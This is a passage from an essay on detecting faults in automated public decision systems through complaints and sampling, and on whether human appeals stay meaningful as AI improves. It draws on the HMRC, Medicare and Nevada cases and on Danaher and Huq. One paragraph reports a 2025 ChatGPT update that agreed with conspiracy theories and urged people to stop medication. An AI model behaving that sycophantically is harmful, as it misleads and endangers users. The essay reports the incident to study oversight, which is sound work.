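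HMRC could have found the fault sooner by sorting the results of its 2024 pilot by place. The pilot had flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had really left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. Across the UK, 43 per cent of the flags were wrong. At that rate, about 55 of the 129 families would have been wrongly flagged, but 101 were, a difference of about eight standard deviations. Northern Ireland had too few of the cases to change the national figure much.

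HMRC told the auditors that formal complaints had stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. But it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the enquiries. An operator that counted only formal complaints would have missed most of the evidence.

Advice NI, a group that helps people with tax and benefits, said it could have warned HMRC about the effect on Northern Ireland if HMRC had told it about the checks. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before it stopped payments, and at first opened only 50 cases a week. A slow start gives people time to complain before a fault has affected thousands.

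The software in this case only matched records, so the case is weak evidence about capable AI. But a far more capable system with the same records would also have had no information about the families' route home.

### Who should sort the complaints

An operator should sort complaints by group, place and model version, and it needs to know how many decisions it made in each category. Sorting by version separates a fault in a new model from a long-standing one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot agree with conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

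That worked without any formal system because the fault affected almost everybody and posts about it were popular. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that a fault affecting a small group would get much less attention. They contrast two American databases, one for complaints about banks and one for vaccine side effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which runs the first, passes each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns. The vaccine database exists to find side effects that people report unusually often, and it has found many.

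The operator is best placed to sort the complaints, since it has all the data and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can put pressure on the operator but often lacks the data. KFF notes, for example, that American insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not how many they received or for which treatments, so an outsider can't tell whether 47 complaints are a lot.

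The inspector general used more detailed data to find patterns that the averages had hidden. A contractor called naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. Insurers and contractors also refused 40 per cent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. The inspector general recommends that the agency that runs Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor.

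Affected people can also pool their complaints themselves, as the 171 French drivers did in the case that led to Uber's fine.

### Errors that nobody complains about

People don't appeal decisions in their favour, so a system that made 30 wrong refusals and 60 wrong grants would draw complaints only about the refusals. If the authority adjusted the system after every successful complaint, it would make the system more generous each time without ever learning about the wrong grants.

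The remedy is to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases again, both grants and refusals, using fresh information and without seeing the first result. This would show how often the system errs in each direction, but it would not replace complaints, which show where errors are concentrated. A sample of 1,000 cases would include only about three of the 300 people wrongly refused in the district.

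Some groups rarely complain. If the 300 people wrongly refused had complained no more often than anybody else, there would have been 20 complaints from the district, the normal number. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51 per cent of Americans were unsure whether they had a legal right to appeal a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 9 per cent thought they didn't. People like Tully, who tell strangers that they manage, may not complain even if they know their rights.

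An operator can look for errors in unappealed decisions by contacting some of the people affected. If Medicare officials picked 400 unappealed refusals at random, gathered the evidence that an appeal would have contained and found 160 of them wrong, they could estimate that about 45 per cent of all refusals were wrong, give or take four or five points. Using appeals alone, they could only place the figure between 9 and 98 per cent.

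Operators can also send upheld refusals to an independent reviewer without requiring a second appeal, as Medicare Advantage does. On HealthCare.gov, patients have to request an outside review, and they did so for about 4 per cent of upheld refusals.

People also can't complain about an error they have no way of noticing. A customer whose insurance costs €10 a month too much gets an ordinary bill, and a job seeker may never learn of a vacancy that software didn't show them. Tully might suspect that 41 is too low, but she doesn't know that a neighbour with similar problems scored 55. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention a study in which people were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour was harmful, partly because they didn't know what others had experienced. Publishing typical scores for typical cases would help. Deciding a random sample of cases again would also help, because it doesn't depend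 on anyone noticing an error.

Finally, people can organise complaints. In the example, 27 extra complaints were enough to make a district stand out. A landlords' association or a group of sellers on a platform could easily produce that many, and could use a chatbot to word each one differently. This is another reason to treat an excess of complaints as grounds for an investigation, not proof of errors. The operator could then check a random sample of decisions from the district, since the organisers can't choose which ones are sampled.

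Drafting tools can make a fault easier to detect if they help people recognise a good case, but they can hide it if they encourage everybody to complain, even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose they raise the ordinary complaint rate from 1 to 5 per cent, while 10 per cent of the people affected by the fault still complain. The district would then have 115 complaints where the authority expected 100, an excess of only about one and a half standard deviations. If the tools also led half of the wrongly refused people to complain, the district would have 235 complaints, and the fault would be more obvious than it was without the tools.

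### When errors become rarer

A better system makes fewer errors, so its faults are harder to detect from complaints. If the fault in the district had affected 30 people instead of 300, the authority would have received about 23 complaints where it expected 20, well within ordinary variation. To detect a fault a tenth as large with the same confidence, it would need about a hundred times as many decisions, because the extra complaints grow in proportion to the number of decisions while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. A single authority would need a century to make that many decisions, but a hundred authorities that used the same model could pool their complaints and find the fault in a year.

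The remaining errors may also be harder to sort into groups. A capable system is unlikely to fail a whole district, but it might underestimate people who have arthritis, live alone and rarely see a doctor. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, there are 9,120 possible groups defined by the answers to three of them. Testing so many groups is feasible, since Dai, Gradu and colleagues found that correcting for 29 groups delayed detection only slightly, and in theory the delay grows slowly with the number of groups. But each group is small, and their test detects equally severe harm sooner in larger groups.

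Better AI could help sort complaints. To find unanticipated uses of its chatbot Claude, Anthropic built software called Clio that groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group. An operator could group the free text of complaints in the same way, and might find that 60 people across the country had mentioned a relative who helped them dress, even though no form had a field for this.

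Complaints can sometimes test the estimate as well as the facts. When Tully receives the letter, she can't show that 41 was too low, but if she falls in May she will have new evidence. If the authority heard from many people who scored around 41 and later fell, it should compare them with people who scored higher. It would need to follow up everybody in the range, because people who don't fall have no reason to call. For questions that no later event can settle, such as whether Tully or her neighbour should get the last allowance, complaint counts show only how many people object.

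The advantage of private facts lasts longer, because reading a file more skilfully doesn't add the facts missing from it. An operator can reduce this advantage by collecting more data, as HMRC did when it added sea and rail crossings to its travel records for the second round of checks. But collecting more data reduces privacy and gives people more entries to check for mistakes. A capable system could ask Tully who helps her in the morning. But she told the assessor that she managed, and she might well tell the system the same, so somebody would still have to talk to her daughter.

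## Does a right of appeal become a formality as AI grows more capable?

Private facts can win an appeal today, but a more capable system might already have them. Suppose a future system has interviewed Tully's daughter, corrected the form and read the medical records, and still scores Tully at 41. Her reviewer has the same file and judges need less well than the system does. An appeal now looks pointless, and the argument for that conclusion has four steps:

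1. An appeal is worth having only if the reviewer can tell when a decision is wrong.
2. A reviewer who judges cases much less well than the system cannot tell.
3. AI systems will come to judge many kinds of cases much better than any human reviewer.
4. Appeals in those cases will therefore become a ritual, in which a person reads the file and confirms the result.

According to *The right to human decision* (2026), governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have a human review important decisions made by AI.

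Weaker reviewers can still recognise some wrong decisions, because they can check a date of birth or a statute and hear evidence that the system never had. The argument that they can't is much stronger when Tully offers nothing new and disputes only the estimate. In such appeals, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them overturn wrong decisions, which becomes harder as wrong decisions become rarer. Anyone who defends these appeals probably has to show that they are worth having even when they don't make decisions more accurate.

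### Reviewers who take the blame

An appeal that has become a formality can be worse than no appeal, because it changes who answers for mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs damage to protect the people inside, but here the nearest person absorbs it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

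A plan in Nevada shows how an appeal could become a formality. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses the state's aim to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence. A human referee would sign the draft if they agreed with it and revise it if they didn't. If they revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

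A referee working 40 hours a week decides about 13 cases a week at three hours each, and would decide 480 at five minutes each. Nobody can reread the transcripts at that pace, and a referee who disagrees with the draft has more work to do and faces an investigation. The investigations could help the department find faults in the tool, but referees will soon learn that agreeing avoids them. If a claimant loses their home because the draft misstated the transcript, the referee will have signed the ruling.

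Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued more broadly in 2022 that people generally can't do the checking that human oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies nonetheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

That is better than abolishing the referee's role, which would leave Nevada's claimants with the same draft and nobody to correct it. The operator should also stay liable for a wrong ruling, whoever signed it. Having a nominal reviewer should give the operator no legal advantage, just as it gave Uber none in Amsterdam.

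### Good results that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that even if everyone agrees the system makes fewer mistakes than officials used to, its decisions could still lack legitimacy, the property that gives a public authority the right to exercise power over people. "Algocracy" is Danaher's term for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part.

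Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. An authority judged only by results could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its decisions more accurate, while a respectful process judged only as a procedure would be beyond criticism even if it led to plainly bad decisions. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even where results improve.

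Danaher argues that people whom an authority can coerce must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. He therefore doesn't think a general description is enough, such as telling taxpayers that a system picks out likely tax evaders but not how. On this view, the care authority can't justify its refusal to Tully merely by showing that its system predicts need better than assessors do.

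Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up such systems, which can produce better results and may be less biased than officials. But Danaher doubts that human review alone can solve the problem, partly because reviewers are poorly equipped to second-guess a system too complex to interpret. Danaher shares the pessimists' doubts about reviewers but not their assumption that accuracy is all that matters.

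*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that being hard to understand makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties the government owes the public, and that algorithmic decision makers don't seem to have those duties in the relevant sense. This is useful because it requires critics to name the duty. But the care authority had a duty to give Tully reasons before it bought any software, and it still has that duty. An appeal is one of the few ways she can hold the authority to it.

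### The people a reviewer can harm

The opposite worry is that an appeal has too much effect. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds that neither accuracy, a person's interest in taking part, the state's duty to reason about individuals, nor wider social harms justifies a general right to a human decision.

Huq argues that on tasks either a person or a machine can do, the machine will often make fewer errors. One study Huq cites estimated that machine predictions in domestic violence cases could have cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent, though other researchers doubt that anyone can predict an individual's violence. American courts also generally treat accuracy as a property of a whole process and don't guarantee a correct result to each person. If Tully insists on a less accurate decision maker for everybody, she is asking other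 people to bear more mistakes.

Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer bad pipes. Families whose pipes the city would otherwise have found and replaced had to wait.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, an outcome happens to about 70 per cent of the people to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance. Calibration in this sense would not be enough for Tully. If 30 of every 100 applicants need an aide, a system that gave every applicant a 30 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell her apart from anyone else. The right would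 also have to cover how well the system distinguishes people who need an aide from those who don't.

Huq also separately discusses cases where a person has evidence the machine can't consider, so the accuracy argument doesn't settle them. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake, without having to be better than the software at background checks in general. Huq's case against having humans decide everything is therefore strong, but it gives only weak grounds for denying people like Taylor an appeal.

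### Being heard

Defenders of appeals can also argue that appeals do more than catch errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, draw on decades of psychological research on procedures. People in these studies judged a procedure fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change the decision. One explanation is that a hearing shows respect. An official who listens to Tully treats her account of her mornings as worth hearing.

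An appeal can also make an authority justify itself in public. If the reviewer has to write down why 41 points means no aide, Tully can show the explanation to a journalist, a councillor or the next applicant. This is valuable even if she loses or the reviewer is worse than the system at estimating need.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* offers a political reason for such procedures. It defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that it is used rightfully, and argues that good performance does not create this belief. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still provoked a crisis of trust over who had allowed them to make the rules.

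Huq is sceptical that taking part matters for its own sake. American law protects it less than one might think. For example, the constitutional right to a lawyer in criminal trials mostly protects a defendant's choice of someone else to speak for them. Huq also warns against basing the case for taking part on "dignity", a word US Supreme Court justices have used in five different senses, according to a 2011 survey.

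A more serious difficulty is that a sham appeal can make people feel heard. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a study in China in which legal form alone, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made people regard even censorship of online speech as more legitimate. Appellants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an appeal is genuine. The argument from voice works only if what Tully says can change the result, the reasons or the rule, and if the authority tells her beforehand which of these the reviewer can change.

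### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues tested whether people want an appeal mainly because it corrects mistakes. In a conjoint experiment, they showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). They also varied in whether they included an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit.

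| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
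| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |

The effect of re-review at an error rate of 30 per cent was within three percentage points of its effect at 10 per cent. If people wanted re-review mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, though they accept other explanations. The descriptions gave no information on how well the re-review worked, and some people may have doubted that it would work in a company that made so many mistakes.

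The experiment also didn't test a system nearly as accurate as the ones the pessimists have in mind. Its best system still rejected one qualified applicant in ten. It is unknown whether people would value an appeal as much against a system that made one mistake in 200.

One result gives the pessimists some support. When the AI screened applicants first, the human saw only those who had passed and chose among them. Job seekers valued this human almost as much as one who could see every application. An employer could therefore win much of the goodwill that comes with human involvement by adding a person who cannot help the applicants its software rejects.

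People may also care more about other features of a review than about who does it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity.

### Would the preference justify worse results?

Adding a human decision maker had about the same effect in this experiment as wrongly rejecting 200 fewer of every 1,000 qualified applicants. This shows that many people would give up some accuracy to have a human decide, but not necessarily that they would accept 200 more wrongful rejections in return. Wang and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an exchange rate.

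The preference for human decision-makers rests partly on beliefs about accuracy. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) had about 9,000 Americans compare decision-makers for either bank loans or the release of defendants before trial. When the human and the algorithm performed equally well on average, people chose the human about 54 per cent of the time for pretrial release and 52 per cent for loans. A majority chose the algorithm once the crime rate under its decisions was at least 8 percentage points lower than under the human's.

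In the pretrial setting, respondents who believed that human decision makers are fairer and more effective chose the human 63 per cent of the time, and those who believed the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. If the first group is mistaken, its preference is a weak reason for letting more people come to harm. Preferences can also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand that AI make government decisions. A right based only on the present preference would then lose its basis.

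If Tully knows the odds and would still rather have a less accurate human decide her case, the authority has a good reason to let her, as long as she carries the risk herself. But with a fixed budget, a wrong grant to one applicant may take an allowance from another, and Tully can't accept that risk on someone else's behalf.

The preference therefore justifies spending money on hearings more than it justifies giving reviewers wide discretion. In the earlier example of a system that was right 99.5 per cent of the time, reviewers who acted on every disagreement added more errors than they removed. They could instead hear everyone who appealed but reverse a refusal only for new evidence or a misapplied rule. This would avoid most of the wrong grants but also lose some of the corrections. A reviewer who suspects that the estimate itself is wrong could send the case to a panel or ask for a follow-up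 visit in three months.

### Questions that skill does not settle

The prediction that AI systems will judge cases better than any reviewer assumes that the cases have correct answers. When a decision depends on which of two needs should come first, a more capable system can forecast the consequences of each choice more accurately, but that doesn't give it the right to choose. An economist who can predict the effects of a tax doesn't get an extra vote on it. Even Huq, who defends machine decisions, accepts that a person might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decided a question of normative reasoning, because the method would be unsuitable however accurate it was elsewhere.

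People seem to share this view. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose that consumers may avoid companies that let algorithms make trade-offs they regard as moral, such as profit against customers' well-being, because, they suggest, people expect algorithms to consider only outcomes. This is evidence about attitudes, and a future system might reason about ethics more consistently than most officials do. Such a system would be a valuable adviser, but people who have to live under a rule have a claim to help make it, even if they reason less well.

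This is also a reason not to let AI systems decide challenges to themselves, even when human reviewers fall behind. Diakopoulos argues that they can't and shouldn't, since a challenge is about norms as well as facts. The power to demand a justification and settle the dispute comes from courts, legislatures, the press and other institutions. If Tully argued that the score ought to count care that is about to end, a system built to produce that score would be judging her by the standard she was disputing. A separate AI system could still check the facts for a human reviewer.

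The argument about values supports the authority of individual reviewers less than it may seem to. A reviewer who prefers Tully to her neighbour from personal conviction has no more right to decide than the system does. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures, set the rules for important systems and publish their reasons. Reviewers would then apply those rules and report unforeseen cases.

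### The power to switch a system off

People can also control a system whose reasoning they can't follow. A football club can dismiss a manager after ten defeats without understanding the tactics, and a council can suspend a scoring system because too many of the people it refused ended up in hospital. Those who make this point can accept everything the pessimists say about reviewers and single cases, and still deny that it makes human control meaningless.

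The weakness is that Tully can't switch anything off. Somebody has to collect the outcomes, complaints or audit results that would persuade a council to act, which may take years. The council also has to be able to manage without the system. Danaher describes Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so workers depend on the algorithm to find anything. A care authority that had dismissed its assessors would be similarly dependent. It would still have the legal power to stop the system, but it couldn't handle the next morning's applications. Care authorities should therefore keep enough trained assessors to decide urgent cases by hand, and have them do so regularly.

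### A water pipe and a last allowance

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different decisions. Suppose Flint had kept its tool, and a household appealed because the tool had ranked its pipe too low for digging. Once a crew digs, everybody can see whether the pipe is defective. Say the city can dig 100 yards a week, and 80 of them have bad pipes when the tool chooses, but only 20 when a reviewer does. If reviewers redirected ten digs a week on a hunch, they would find two bad pipes instead of eight, and six more families with bad pipes would wait longer.

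The pessimists are mostly right here, since an appeal that merely disagrees with the ranking should fail, and little is lost if such appeals become a formality. A household with a plumber's photograph of a corroded pipe has a much stronger case. The city can record how often the digs it grants on appeal find a bad pipe, to learn how much weight to give photographs, neighbours' reports and reviewers' instincts. It should also dig a few randomly chosen yards, because otherwise nobody would find the bad pipes that the tool had ranked low. If the tool's success rate fell from 80 to 30 per cent, the council could withdraw the tool without knowing why the rate fell.

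Suppose the care authority has money for one more allowance, and two people qualify. An aide would probably save Tully from a fall. Her neighbour, who is 52 and recovering from a stroke, could probably return to work with one. Even if the system's forecasts for both are perfect, no later event can show who should have come first, so the reviewer's lack of forecasting skill doesn't matter here.

If the law puts the prevention of injury first, the reviewer can apply it. If the law sets no priority, the system still has to rank the two applicants, so somebody has already chosen one, perhaps a developer who decided what the score should measure. Tully's appeal can make the authority state that priority and defend it. She may still lose, but the neighbour, the newspapers and the council will then know which priority the authority has been applying, and the council can change it. The appeal becomes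 a formality only if the reviewer must confirm the ranking and cannot refer the question to people who can change the priority.
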